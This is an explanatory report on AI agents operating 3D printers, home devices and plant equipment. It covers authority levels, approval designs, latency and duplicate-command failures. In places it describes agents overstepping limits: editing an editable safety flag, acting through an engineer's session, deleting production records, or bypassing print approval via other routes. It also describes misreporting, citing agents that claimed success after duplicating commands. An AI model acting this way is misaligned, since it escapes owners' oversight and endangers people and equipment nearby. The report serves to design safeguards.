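# AI control of 3D printers, connected devices and automated supply chains: physical risks and safeguards

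## How a software command becomes a physical action

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (a model trained on text that can read instructions and write replies) to choose actions and carry them out through other software. Most agents work on files, websites and databases. Some now also operate 3D printers, household appliances, heating and ventilation equipment and, by placing orders, other people's factories. The language model outputs only text, which a chain of fairly ordinary software and electronics turns into heat or motion. That chain determines where the risks lie and where safeguards can go.

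### From a request to a hot nozzle

Suppose a person asks an agent for a replacement bracket. The agent finds or generates a digital model, and a program called a slicer cuts the model into layers and works out a path for each. The slicer saves these paths as G-code, the line-by-line instructions that 3D printers and machine tools execute. Even a small part takes thousands of lines. The line `M109 S215` means "heat the nozzle to 215 °C and wait until it gets there". The line `G1 X50 Y20 F3000` moves the head to a point 50 mm along one axis and 20 mm along the other, at 3,000 mm a minute.

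To start the job, the agent calls a tool, which is a function that another program makes available to it. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside software. An MCP server is a program that offers a device's functions to an agent as tools. The agent can retrieve a list of functions from the server and then call one, so developers do not have to build knowledge of that particular machine into the model beforehand. This is much of the protocol's appeal for factories, according to *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (2025). The standard fixes the message format and how the two sides connect, but *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) notes that it leaves the boundaries on the application's side unspecified. Whether a person has to approve the job before the printer starts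 therefore depends on how a developer built the application.

The request then crosses a network, either directly to the printer or through the manufacturer's cloud service. Many connected devices use MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol. The device keeps a connection open to a central server, called the broker, and subscribes to a named topic. The broker passes on whatever a permitted sender publishes on that topic, and a message from an agent can look exactly like one from the owner's phone.

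The controller, at the far end, is the electronics and software next to a machine that drive its actuators in real time. An actuator is a device that turns a signal into a physical effect, such as a motor, heater, valve or lock. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes this arrangement as a control loop in which a sensor measures something, the controller compares the measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and the actuator changes the process. Here the agent supplied the setpoint of 215 °C once, and the controller holds the nozzle at that temperature by adjusting the heater's power, without the agent's involvement.

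*LLM-3D Print* (Jadhav, Pak and Barati Farimani, 2024) describes such a chain, built with a real consumer printer. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date, but the parts between the model and the motors are still a good illustration. The agents sent commands to Moonraker, a program that exposes the printer's settings over a network. Klipper, open-source printer software on a desktop computer, interpreted the G-code, and a control board drove the motors. Two cameras provided feedback. After each layer, the print paused, the head moved aside, and the model examined photographs before the next layer began.

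Devices often send back less information than that. In *ControlAnything* (2026), a coding agent connected a headset wearer's hand movements to real devices, including a gimbal (a motorised mount). The gimbal's reply showed that it had accepted a command, but the logs held no reliable angle, so the author had to check by eye whether it had turned.

### The levels of an industrial plant

The chain from command to physical action is longer in a waterworks or chemical plant than in a desktop printer. Engineers usually describe this longer chain with the Purdue model, a scheme from the 1990s that sorts equipment into levels. The lower levels hold operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment rather than handle office work. The main device at these levels is the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and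 drives machines in a repeating cycle.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, matches the levels to uses of AI:

| Level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
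| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line, including operators' screens | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, including archives of plant data | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and company networks | Agents and language models for workflow, analysis of plant data together with office data |

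Narrower machine learning models, such as one that predicts when a bearing will fail, typically work at levels 0 to 3 of the Purdue model. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly with data exported from the plant. For security, NIST advises plants that follow the Purdue model to use firewalls to stop level 4 devices from communicating directly with levels 0, 1 or 2.

An agent with a tool for changing setpoints doesn't fit neatly into the table. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) gave language-model agents write access to a working air-handling plant at a Korean research institute, built from commercial equipment. A server beside the plant hosts its AI assistant, and the agents' setpoint changes went through a software check to the equipment that the PLC runs. These agents were doing the work of level 2 or 3. Home printers fit the table even less well, since they have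 almost no separation into levels and a model in a distant data centre may be two or three network hops from a heater. The table is best read as a description of where these systems usually sat in late 2025, since the technology doesn't prevent them from being used at other levels.

### Milliseconds and seconds

A PLC repeats the same cycle of steps. Rockwell Automation's *Execution rules* lists eight, including reading the inputs, running the program, updating the outputs and sleeping until the next cycle. In Siemens' *Interpretation of the measured variable "PN reaction time" via process image*, a system whose program takes 10 milliseconds reacts to an input in 12 milliseconds at best, 20 typically and 26 at worst. The reaction time depends on when in the cycle the signal arrives, because a signal that just misses one reading of the inputs has to wait for the next.

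AI agents are far slower than programmable logic controllers (PLCs). *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) reports how quickly language models directed a humanoid robot. The median time per operator command was between 4.4 and 5.9 seconds for three cloud models with no limit on their message budget, and 1.3 seconds for a small model on a local graphics card. A PLC on a 10-millisecond cycle completes more than 400 cycles in 4.4 seconds. In one long session that did not reuse already processed text, the median rose from 17.6 seconds early on to 85 seconds near the end.

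One command may also need several calls to the model. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) gives a simple estimate for a decision that takes $N$ calls:

$$T \approx N\,(t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{tool}} + t_{\text{net}})$$

The total delay is the time for the model to answer, the tool to run and the network to carry the messages. The ten requests in *ControlAnything* used 73 model calls, with a median time of 3.48 seconds per call, or roughly 25 seconds of model time per request. A robot that acts on a camera image from several seconds ago may reach for an object that is no longer there.

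Agents usually take seconds to respond, but small specialised models can be faster. *Trail* (2026), a system for controlling smart homes on local hardware, had a median response time of about 0.17 seconds over 500 requests, and another system in the same comparison took 0.08 seconds. That is fast enough for a light switch, but it is still several PLC cycles, and one in ten *Trail* requests took 0.8 seconds or longer.

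The usual answer is to divide the work, with the agent choosing targets and conventional code doing the fast control. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, write this down as a control law. Without the terms for neighbouring machines, it reads:

$$u(t) = \kappa\big(x(t);\ \theta(t_k)\big), \qquad t_k \le t < t_{k+1}$$

Here $u$ is the signal to the actuator, $x$ is the current state of the machine and $\kappa$ is the fast controller. The agent contributes only $\theta$, a set of targets or limits, which it updates at the moments $t_k$. Between updates, the controller keeps responding to $x$ every few milliseconds while $\theta$ stays fixed. The data the agent used to choose $\theta$ is already old when the new value takes effect. If the next call fails, the old value remains in force. For example, if an agent sets a nozzle to 215 °C and then crashes, the nozzle stays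 at 215 °C unless some other mechanism turns it off.

Slow processes suit this division well. In *ThermoLLM* (2026), a simulation study, a language model sets heating and cooling setpoints for five zones of a building every 15 minutes. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) consider cloud models suitable where a decision can wait tens of seconds, but not where a plant must react within milliseconds. Similarly, in an experiment by Rosenthal, summarised in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), a language model placed above the conventional controllers of a distillation column helped the column reach unusual targets, but did worse than a standard predictive controller at rejecting disturbances.

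Agents usually set targets, mostly for practical reasons. But *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes earlier research in which agents adjusted actuator settings themselves on an industrial temperature task.

Pausing a printer can also cause physical problems. When Jadhav and colleagues paused theirs while the model computed its response, molten plastic kept oozing from the nozzle. They had to print a sacrificial cylinder beside the part to catch it, and the pauses still left stray strings of plastic that the model's adjustments never fully removed.

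### What counts as unsupervised actuation

Unsupervised actuation is a physical action that software starts without a person approving it or watching it closely enough to stop it in time. An action is supervised if a person does either.

How quickly a supervisor must be able to intervene depends on the machine. In Joo and Kim's plant, the moisture measurement that the agents were trying to change reached its target band 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command, so checking the screen every five minutes would have counted as supervision. When a robot arm is about to strike a hand, even someone watching constantly may not be able to stop it in time.

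Remote control by a person falls outside the definition. An engineer who opens a valve from another city has chosen that action, and the software only transmits the command. A thermostat is a harder case, because it switches on a boiler without anyone approving or watching. It differs from an agent because a person approved its rule, which is fixed and covers one heater. Anyone who knows the setpoint and the room temperature can predict what it will do. An agent chooses from a wide range of actions when it acts, and the same prompt can produce different choices on different occasions. The distinction is less clear for PLC programs written by language models, which *PLCWorld* (2026) benchmarks. Once loaded, such a program runs as predictably as any other. Treating it as fixed automation is reasonable if a competent person reviewed it first, but seems hard to justify if nobody did.

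A print that a person approves in the evening may run all night. With an ordinary G-code file, the unattended print is a risk, but it is not unsupervised actuation, because the person accepted a known sequence of moves and temperatures. This is no longer true if an agent can change the settings during the print. In work by Jadhav and colleagues, agents altered speed and material flow during prints, and in one test with a flexible plastic the model raised the nozzle temperature from 190 °C to 220 °C. If an agent did that at 3 a.m. while everyone was asleep, the change would be a new action that nobody had approved. An approval covers only what the person could know when giving it, so each new choice by the agent needs its own approval.

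The other awkward case is a person who approves fifty commands at once. One approval plausibly covers them all if each command prints a copy of the same bracket. But if they are fifty different changes to heaters, locks and pumps, a person who presses "accept all" after ten seconds has had a fifth of a second for each. A command should count as approved only if the person had enough information and time to refuse it. By that standard most of the fifty are unsupervised, even though a log would show fifty approvals. The fiftieth command also acts on equipment that the previous forty-nine have already changed, and the person saw only the equipment's state before the first.

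### How physical errors differ from software errors

Physical errors take time to appear. When an agent changes a temperature setpoint and reads the value back a second later, the reading shows that the controller stored the number, but the room's temperature has hardly changed. In four of Joo and Kim's six temperature runs, the test chamber needed about an hour to reach its target band. It never reached the band in the other two; the agent issued no command for three hours in one, and the other ended after 41 minutes. An agent that checks too early can mistake a bad command for a harmless one, or move the setpoint further because nothing seems to be happening. People have the same difficulty, and CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice.

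Undoing a command doesn't necessarily undo its effect. The chamber responds with a time constant of about three hours, so if a wrong setpoint had shifted its temperature, over a third of the shift would remain three hours after someone restored the old value. The air does eventually recover, but some effects are permanent. Jadhav and colleagues excluded one common printing defect from their study, in which a layer lands out of line with those below it, because the only remedy is to throw the part away. Operators can often restart an office system or restore it from a saved copy, but NIST warns that even a restart may be unacceptable in a plant, where the process has to keep running and a sudden stop can do damage.

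People who have nothing to do with the system may also be hurt. NIST's list of possible consequences of an incident includes injury or death of employees and, as a separate entry, of "persons in the community", along with releases of hazardous material and contaminated products. A fire or chemical release can injure anyone nearby, whereas software errors usually harm outsiders because an organisation held a record about them, as in a data leak. Neighbours in the flat above an overnight print, for example, did not choose the printer or the agent and have no controls to stop the print.

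## Which machines AI systems command, and with how much authority

Two agents can run on the same language model and connect to the same printer, yet one can only read the nozzle temperature while the other can set it. The difference lies in the tools and permissions that someone gave them. Five degrees of authority cover most arrangements. Suppose a nozzle is at 205 °C and the plastic in it prints best at 215 °C:

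| Degree of authority | What the agent can do | What happens to the nozzle |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Retrieve measurements, job status and camera images | The agent reports 205 °C |
| Advise | Recommend an action that a person then carries out separately | The agent recommends 215 °C and the owner sets it on the printer's screen |
| Propose and wait for approval | Prepare a command that runs only after a person accepts it | The agent prepares the change and the owner clicks "approve" |
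| Act within fixed limits | Carry out commands without asking, inside limits tighter than a human operator's | The agent sets 215 °C, but software would refuse 320 °C |
| Act freely | Do anything a human operator of the machine could do | The agent sets any temperature the printer accepts |

An AI system that only reads data or gives advice has no tool that can change the machine. Its bad advice can still contribute to an accident, but a person has to carry it out. When an agent proposes a command and waits for approval, one click runs it, so hasty approvals can let the machine act without real supervision. An agent that acts within fixed limits or acts freely normally operates the machine unsupervised, unless someone happens to be watching.

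A limit counts as fixed only if it is enforced and the agent can't change it. An instruction to the agent such as "never heat above 230 °C" doesn't qualify, because the model will usually follow it but nothing forces it to. A setting in a file that the agent can edit doesn't qualify either. An agent can count as acting freely even though the machine's own controller may reject a command or shut off a heater, as it would for a human operator.

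Many systems give an agent different degrees of authority over different actions. A printer tool may let an agent pause a job without asking but require the owner's approval to start a new one, which is sensible because stopping is usually safer. The owner can often change these permissions with one setting, so it is hard to tell how much authority a product has without knowing its configuration.

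### 3D printers

Developers of printer tools publish documentation detailed enough to compare what each tool lets an agent do. *MCP Server For 3D Printing* announces one of the narrowest tools, a cloud server from OctoEverywhere, a project that gives owners remote access to their printers. A connected agent can read a printer's status, retrieve a webcam picture, and pause, cancel or resume a job. The announcement lists no command for starting a new print or setting a temperature, though OctoEverywhere plans to add more commands. Owners can disable the control commands on the project's website, which leaves the agent with read-only access.

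Resuming a print deserves more caution than pausing or cancelling one, because it sets the print head moving again, perhaps while someone who paused the job has a hand inside the printer. OctoEverywhere also reports more than 300,000 users, but that figure covers its whole remote-access service, so it doesn't show how many people let an AI control a printer.

*Klipper MCP Server*, an entry in Glama's directory of MCP servers, describes a server that exposes over 100 functions to an AI agent. Some set heater temperatures or adjust the current to the motors, and one disables crash detection on printers that swap tools. Another, `run_gcode`, executes any G-code command. That function alone lets an agent do most of what a person at the printer's console could do, so the number of functions is a poor measure of an agent's authority.

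The default settings block much of this. A setting called `ARMED` starts as false, and G-code execution and temperature changes work only after the owner sets it to true. Deleting files, restoring a configuration and rebooting the system require a PIN. The server also logs all operations and has an emergency stop.

These defaults give less protection than they appear to. Glama's entry gives a request to set the bed to 60 °C and the nozzle to 210 °C as a basic example of use. That request requires `ARMED` to be true, so anyone who wants to set temperatures this way will switch it on, and it then stays on for later commands. The default PIN is 123456. The documentation lists G-code execution and temperature changes as the operations that need `ARMED`, but not starting a print, even though a print file consists of G-code and normally contains temperature commands. If an agent can upload and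 start a file while `ARMED` is false, it can heat the nozzle that way.

The limit also may not be fixed, because `ARMED` is a line in a configuration file on the printer's computer. The setup instructions have the owner connect through VS Code, a code editor whose AI assistants can often edit files and run commands. An assistant that can log in to the printer's computer could change the setting.

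#### What Kiln does by default

Kiln, an open-source MCP server with about 880 tools, works with printers from Bambu Lab, Creality, Prusa and many other makers. The package page for version 1.6.0, from 25 November 2026, states that an agent can go from intent to physical object "with zero human intervention", which seems to conflict with its statement that "you approve every print".

According to the safety rules in Kiln's README, by default a person must approve every print, either in the AI application's approval dialog, by typing an on-screen code, or at the terminal. Stopping, pausing or watching a print never requires approval. The owner can waive approval for up to a day, waive it permanently for a named printer, or switch on automatic printing. The phrase "zero human intervention" is accurate only after one of these choices, unless it refers just to the steps between approval and the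 finished part.

In June 2026, according to its documentation, Kiln required an agent to show the user a rendered preview before printing. Once the user approved it, the software issued a short-lived, single-use token for that file on that printer. This was a fairly strong design, because the agent couldn't use the approval for a coaster to print something else or save it to print overnight.

The token requirement did not apply to resumed prints. Kiln has a paid feature that adds a new shape to a paused print and then finishes the job. If the software treats this as a resumption, the finished object differs from the one the owner approved in the preview.

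A printer can also heat up without printing. The June documentation for Kiln lists a tool that sets temperatures, and the current version has another that heats the nozzle and pushes out plastic to test for a clog. Kiln's developers describe its approval rule as covering prints, so the safety of other heating depends more on limits. The software caps the nozzle at 300 °C and the bed at 130 °C, and a watchdog cools idle heaters after 30 minutes by default. The nozzle cap prevents extreme settings, but it is still about 85 °C above the temperature in the bracket example. Any approval rule that covers only prints has the same gap. For instance, another server in Glama's directory lets an agent start and stop the heated dryer that some Bambu Lab printers use for their plastic.

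Kiln also lets agents add G-code checking rules during a session, and a rule's action can be "allow". If an added rule could override a built-in limit, that limit would not be fixed in the sense used here.

#### Printer makers and print farms

Some printer makers now offer AI control themselves. In November 2026 the Czech manufacturer Prusa Research launched its own MCP connection, so owners of its printers no longer need a hobbyist's add-on to start a print from a conversation. Dobrozenský's *Řekněte ChatGPT nebo Claudovi, co chcete vytisknout* reports that ChatGPT or Claude can use the connection to find a model, check the loaded plastic, start the print and monitor it. According to Sedlák's *České 3D tiskárny Průša lze nyní ovládat přes ChatGPT, Claude či Gemini*, the service is free and also works with Google's Gemini.

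Bambu Lab's *Third party integration* describes firmware that now requires authorization for certain commands, both through the company's cloud and in the normal local-network mode. A separate developer mode has different rules, and Kiln needs it to start or control prints, although it can read the printer's status without it. An owner who wants an agent to run the printer therefore has to take it out of the modes in which the manufacturer's usual authorization applies.

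General-purpose agents can operate printers too. Stevenson (2026), in *AI Agent 3D Printing Project Shows Automated Printer Control*, describes add-ons by João Silva that let an agent program called Hermes control a Flashforge printer. Hermes also does tasks such as answering email and monitoring websites, so the same program may read messages from strangers and be able to switch on a heater. The directory page for OctoEverywhere's *3D Printer MCP Server* lists a connector to SimplyPrint, which manages print farms (collections of printers that run as one operation). An AI can monitor, queue and control prints through this connector, so a mistake in a queued job could repeat across many machines.

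On most desktop printers, someone still has to remove the finished part before the next job can start. This is an accidental safeguard, because it brings a person to the machine between prints. Kiln reinforces it by refusing to print over a part that its records still list on the plate until a person or a camera check confirms that the plate is clear.

Robots may eventually handle finished prints without human help. *AI Robot Learns Post-Print Handling Eight Moves At A Time* (Stevenson, 2026) describes ChunkVLA-AM, a research demonstration in which a seven-billion-parameter AI model controls a robot arm that does this work. The model predicts eight movements from one camera image, and the arm performs all eight before the camera takes another. If a part slips during the first movement, the model won't have a new image until the eighth is over. Combined with automatic printing, such an arm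 could keep a printer working for days without anyone entering the room.

### Homes

Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home use language models to interpret requests and can control the lights, plugs and thermostats that a household has connected. A request such as "turn off the heater" is remote control, because the person has chosen the action. A vaguer request gives the assistant more authority. If someone asks for the house to be cosy by six, for example, the assistant might choose to turn on a plug-in heater in an empty living room.

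Extra confirmation is easiest to add for devices whose risks are obvious. Both companies' older assistants could ask for a spoken PIN before unlocking a door, though they switched lamps without one. A smart plug is harder to classify because it may power a lamp in summer and a heater in winter.

Home Assistant, open-source software that connects household devices from different makers, lets the owner choose which devices a language model can operate. That list is a fixed limit as long as the assistant can't edit it, but the owner has to know what each item on it does. The OctoPrint integration for Home Assistant adds buttons that pause or resume a print and shut down the system. A separate add-on for Klipper printers also has a button that starts the next print in the queue, according to Moonraker Home Assistant's *Controls*.

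These buttons exist for ordinary dashboards and automations, but they have the same effect if an AI presses them. An owner might require approval for every print in one application and then, for convenience, give a home assistant access to the queue button. The assistant's command goes straight to the printer's software, bypassing the approval step. An AI's authority over a printer therefore depends on the most permissive route to it.

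### Factories and laboratories

Factories have been more cautious, at least officially. *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, in Manufacturing Business Technology, reports that most plants have not formally deployed agents in their operational technology. Vendors' descriptions of "autonomous" factories can give a different impression, so it helps to check what the agents change.

NVIDIA's Factory Operations Blueprint, a reference design in early access, uses the example of a production line that mounts components on circuit boards (NVIDIA, 2026). When an automatic inspection flags a board, one agent inspects it again and another arranges for a robot to carry it to a repair station. A third looks for the cause in the production data, and the result is a PDF report with evidence and a recommended correction.

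The agents in this example have more authority over transport than over production. They can have a board moved, but they can only recommend a correction to the production line, and somebody else has to act on it. That division seems sensible, because an unnecessary trip to the repair station wastes a little time, while a wrong machine setting could spoil every board that follows. NVIDIA leaves developers to define which decisions need an operator's review, so the division could vary between factories. One factory could require approval for each robot trip, and another could let agents act within limits. The company demonstrated the transport agent in Isaac Sim, its robot simulator, which provides little evidence of how the agent performs around real robots and people.

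At Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, the agents have an advisory role. The plant makes more than a thousand products a year and often has to rearrange its production lines. According to NVIDIA, when a rush order arrives, agents run simulations that weigh costs, existing orders, supplies and the current setup of the lines, so a planner doesn't have to query each system by hand. This task doesn't require an agent to write to a controller. NVIDIA, which sells the underlying technology, puts the potential savings at up to 20%.

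Other announcements are less specific about authority. IndustryWeek's *Rockwell’s Singapore Lighthouse Plant Heavily Leverages AI* (2026) describes a Rockwell Automation factory that uses AI ranging from older machine learning to new agentic systems. The word "agentic" doesn't show how much authority those systems have, because people use it both for software that drafts a maintenance schedule and for software that changes a setpoint. CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) reports on an industry conference held in Beijing from 1 to 3 December 2026 and a forum on how to test the reliability of industrial agents and make them work together. The forum suggests the industry is still working on both problems, but it doesn't show how many factories use such agents.

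Joo and Kim's research project at a single air-handling plant shows that agents can send commands to real plant equipment. Commercial factories therefore use cautious arrangements because their operators choose to, rather than because of a technical barrier.

Language models gained this kind of authority early in automated laboratories. In 2023 chemists at Carnegie Mellon University built Coscientist, in which GPT-4, which is now far out of date, planned chemical reactions and wrote the code that ran a liquid-handling robot and a heater. People still moved the sample plates between machines by hand. A laboratory robot usually works with small quantities in a confined space, which limits the damage from a mistaken command, but it matters more which chemicals the robot handles than which plastic a printer uses to make a bracket.

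### Access through an engineer's computer

An agent can also reach plant equipment without anyone deciding to connect it. Suppose an engineer installs an agent on a work laptop to summarise log files. The agent runs under the engineer's user account, so it can open the same programs and files. If the engineer is logged in to a remote-access portal or a SCADA dashboard (the screens from which operators supervise and control a plant), the agent may be able to use that session. Any command it sent would come from an authorised account, and the plant's logs would record it under the engineer's name.

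Firewalls between the office and the plant offer little protection when an agent works through an engineer's session, because they block only unauthorised connections and the session is authorised. The agent can do whatever the engineer can, so if the engineer can change setpoints, the agent can change them freely, even though no manager chose to give it that authority.

Manufacturing Business Technology gives two hypothetical examples of the problem. In one, an engineer asks an agent to speed up a laptop, and the agent deletes large unused files that turn out to be archived production records on a shared plant drive. In the other, a technician loses a remote connection after a software update and removes the update on an agent's recommendation. This restores the connection but also brings back the security flaw that the update had fixed.

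No machine moves in either case, and in the second the agent only gives advice. The two cases also don't show that such incidents are common. Cyolo, which sells access control for industrial sites and so has a commercial interest in the argument, makes it in nearly the same words in *AI Agents in OT*. Still, the mechanism is just how user accounts work, and an agent that could delete a file through an engineer's account could also change a valve if the account allowed it.

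It is no longer safe to assume that an agent will be harmless in a plant it has never seen because industrial equipment is specialised and varies a lot. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models did both in an isolated laboratory run by the consulting firm Booz Allen.

Most of the remedies in Manufacturing Business Technology are standard, such as limiting each account to the permissions its work requires and dividing the plant network into zones. For agents specifically, the most useful step is probably a separate account. An agent that only summarises logs could then have read-only access, and the plant's records would distinguish its actions from the engineer's. A separate account doesn't help if the agent can use the engineer's open session, so the engineer would also need to run the agent on a computer, or at least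 under a login, that has no connection to the plant's controls.

### The systems compared

The table shows how much authority the AI system has in each arrangement, with separate rows where a setting changes that authority. Someone standing next to a printer can still switch it off at the wall socket, whatever the software permits.

| System and status | What the AI can change | Degree of authority | Who can stop it |
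|---|---|---|---|
| OctoEverywhere cloud server (announced service) | Pause, cancel or resume a print | Act within fixed limits; read only if the owner disables control | The owner, through the website or at the printer |
| Klipper server in Glama's directory, `ARMED` false (released software) | Some printer functions, but no direct G-code or temperature commands | Act within fixed limits, if the agent can't edit the setting | The owner, through the emergency stop or by stopping the server |
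| The same server, `ARMED` true | Heaters, motors and any G-code | Act freely, apart from operations that need the PIN | The owner, by the same means |
| Kiln, default settings (released software) | Start prints after approval; pause and stop them without it | Propose and wait for new prints | The owner, by refusing approval or stopping the print |
| Kiln, automatic printing on | Start prints without asking, below the temperature caps | Act within fixed limits | The owner, by stopping the print or switching the option off |
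| Moonraker Home Assistant buttons that an owner opens to an AI (possible setup) | Start the next queued print; pause, resume or cancel | Act within fixed limits | The owner, with the emergency stop button or by removing the AI's access |
| Planning agents at Siemens' Erlangen factory (use described by NVIDIA) | Simulated production plans | Advise | The planner, by rejecting the plan |
| NVIDIA factory blueprint (early access) | Robot transport of parts | Propose and wait, or act within fixed limits, as the developer chooses | An operator, where the developer requires review |
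| Agent on an engineer's logged-in computer (informal access) | Whatever the engineer's account can change | Act freely | The engineer, if watching; plant staff, if they notice |

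## When the software's picture of the machine is wrong

Limits on an agent's authority do little to stop it from issuing a permitted command based on wrong information about the machine. For example, starting a print is reasonable if the plate is empty and somebody wants the part, but if the last part is still on the plate, the same command can drive the print head into it.

Software can be wrong about the machine it controls in several ways. A command may arrive after the situation that justified it has passed, or run twice because the sender never learned that it ran the first time. Software may start the next step before the machine has finished the last one. An agent may also mistake a real machine for a simulation. A real accident with 3D printers illustrates late and repeated commands, while most of the evidence on unfinished actions comes from simulated plants and robots. The evidence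 on the last failure comes from cybersecurity tests that involved no machinery.

### The Bambu Lab outage of 15 August 2023

On 15 August 2023, some Bambu Lab printers started jobs that nobody had just asked for. AI played no part in this. The commands came from ordinary cloud software, and the company explained the fault in two reports. Bambu Lab's *Update for Cloud Downtime* (2023), the later and more specific one, gives this sequence:

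1. The cloud service used MQTT to communicate with the printers. One of its two MQTT clients timed out and lost its connection.
2. The service usually restores a lost connection automatically. This time it reported success, but the connection was still down.
3. Messages telling printers to start a job accumulated.
4. The service detected a second connection failure and reconnected, this time successfully.
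5. It then sent the accumulated messages, and printers that were idle when they received one started printing.

The outage ran from 10:03 to 11:10 UTC and again from 12:11 to 12:23, according to Bambu Lab's *Initial Investigation in the Bambu Cloud Temporary Outage* (2023). The company didn't publish delays for individual jobs, but a message stuck since the start of the outage would have been between one and two and a half hours old, depending on which reconnection released it. In California, the outage began at 3:03 a.m. TechRadar's *Did your 3D printer start printing all on its own?* (2023), citing The Verge, reports that users woke up to failed prints or second copies of earlier ones.

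Bambu Lab's first report had given a different explanation, which the company labelled an assumption. The cloud sent jobs to printers but received no confirmation. Some users certainly responded by sending the jobs again by hand, and the company suspected that its own service had also retried automatically. A printer could therefore finish a job that the cloud still recorded as outstanding, and the cloud would send it again once service resumed.

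The two explanations, repeated commands and late commands, could both be true of the same print. If a user pressed "print", saw nothing happen and tried again successfully, the original command would be both late and a duplicate when it finally arrived. That would fit Fabbaloo's *Unintended Printathon* (2023), which describes the unexpected jobs as apparent repeats of each printer's last job. Some printers completed a good second copy. Others printed on top of the first copy, which was still on the plate, and in some cases the print head struck it and damaged the machine. Bambu Lab offered spare parts for damaged printers and filament to replace what the outage had wasted.

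Automatic retries also made the outage worse. When the overloaded cloud service didn't answer print requests in time, Bambu Studio, the company's desktop program, immediately resent them, which added to the load.

### Why an agent that retries makes this likelier

An agent that tells a printer to start and receives no answer is in the same position as those users. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities after such a timeout: the command may have failed before it ran, may still be on its way, or may have worked without the result being visible yet. Sending it again is harmless only if it failed. The paper considers a retry justified if there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later, or if the receiver guarantees that a repeat will do nothing extra.

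An agent should check whether a command worked before retrying it, and current models do this well when the check can reveal the answer. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated software services, such as billing and email, with deliberately injected network faults. When a command had worked and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of episodes. When the command was still in transit, they repeated it in 56%, because they checked, found nothing and sent it again before the original arrived. When the network itself delivered a command twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of episodes, as the agent saw a normal success message and had no reason to check.

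A better model wouldn't fully solve the in-transit case. Li's proof compares two situations. In one, the command is lost for good, so an agent trying to finish the job must eventually resend it, say after ten minutes. In the other, the command is delayed by more than ten minutes. The agent can observe only the same things during those ten minutes in both situations, so it resends the command in both, and in the second the original still arrives, creating a duplicate. An agent that relies on checking alone can avoid this only by knowing the longest possible delay and waiting that long. With simulated delays of 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of episodes.

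Bambu Lab's stuck messages were commands that had been sent but had not yet arrived. An agent watching an affected printer during the outage would have seen an idle machine and no job, just as it would if the command had been lost. If its printer tool tried three times per call and the agent called the tool three times, nine start messages could have been waiting when the connection returned. A person might retry too, but would probably give up sooner or walk over to the printer. An agent working overnight can't walk over, and the problem might not appear in its final report. In Li's tests, agents reported success in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated something.

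The standard fix is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a command and reuses whenever it retries. The receiver carries out the command once and ignores repeats with the same key. When Li added keys to every command that needed one, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%, and the remaining ones came from agents that had left out the key or changed it between attempts. The tests involved no machines, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often printers would repeat commands, but the proof applies equally to printers. A printer should probably store its own record of used keys, since a check in the cloud can't catch a duplicate that arises between the cloud and the printer.

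Some machine commands are harmless to repeat, even without an idempotency key. Setting a nozzle to 215 °C twice leaves it at 215 °C, whereas repeating a command to move the head 10 mm further moves it 20 mm in total. But a command that is harmless to repeat can still be dangerous when it arrives late. If the owner has switched the heater off and is cleaning the nozzle by hand, a delayed command to heat it to 215 °C could cause a burn. An idempotency key wouldn't prevent this, because the printer hasn't received that key before and would treat the command as new.

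*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei system for agents that control devices, applies a stricter rule to uncertain commands. The software keeps an action marked as unresolved until it has evidence of the result, and allows a retry only if the evidence shows that the action failed. Repeating a confirmed action because the world has changed counts as a new action, so an agent may reopen a cabinet that has since closed. But if the agent has tried to put an object inside and can't tell whether it succeeded, it must look again or stop. In simulated household tests where the evidence never arrived, the system made no improper repeats. Some jobs remain unfinished as a result, which seems acceptable for a printer, since a missing bracket costs less than a broken print head.

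### What Bambu Lab's remedies would catch

In August 2023 Bambu Lab announced three main changes to its printers. They would discard outdated print commands, check that the plate was clear or prompt the user to confirm it, and monitor their heaters for faults.

The timestamp check is meant to stop late commands. With a five-minute limit, for example, a printer would reject a job sent at 10:05 that arrived at 11:10. Bambu Lab had already added the check to its servers and planned to add it to the printers' firmware. The firmware check matters more because a server can't account for delays after a message leaves it. However, the check doesn't stop a duplicate command from a retry sent ten seconds earlier, which is well within the limit.

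The time a command was sent also doesn't show how old the agent's information was. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on robot arms in a simulator where objects kept moving during each 8-second model delay. Some events lasted only 16 to 20 seconds, so an agent had time for about two decisions. For fast-changing tasks, a command should therefore include both the time it was sent and the time of the observation it was based on.

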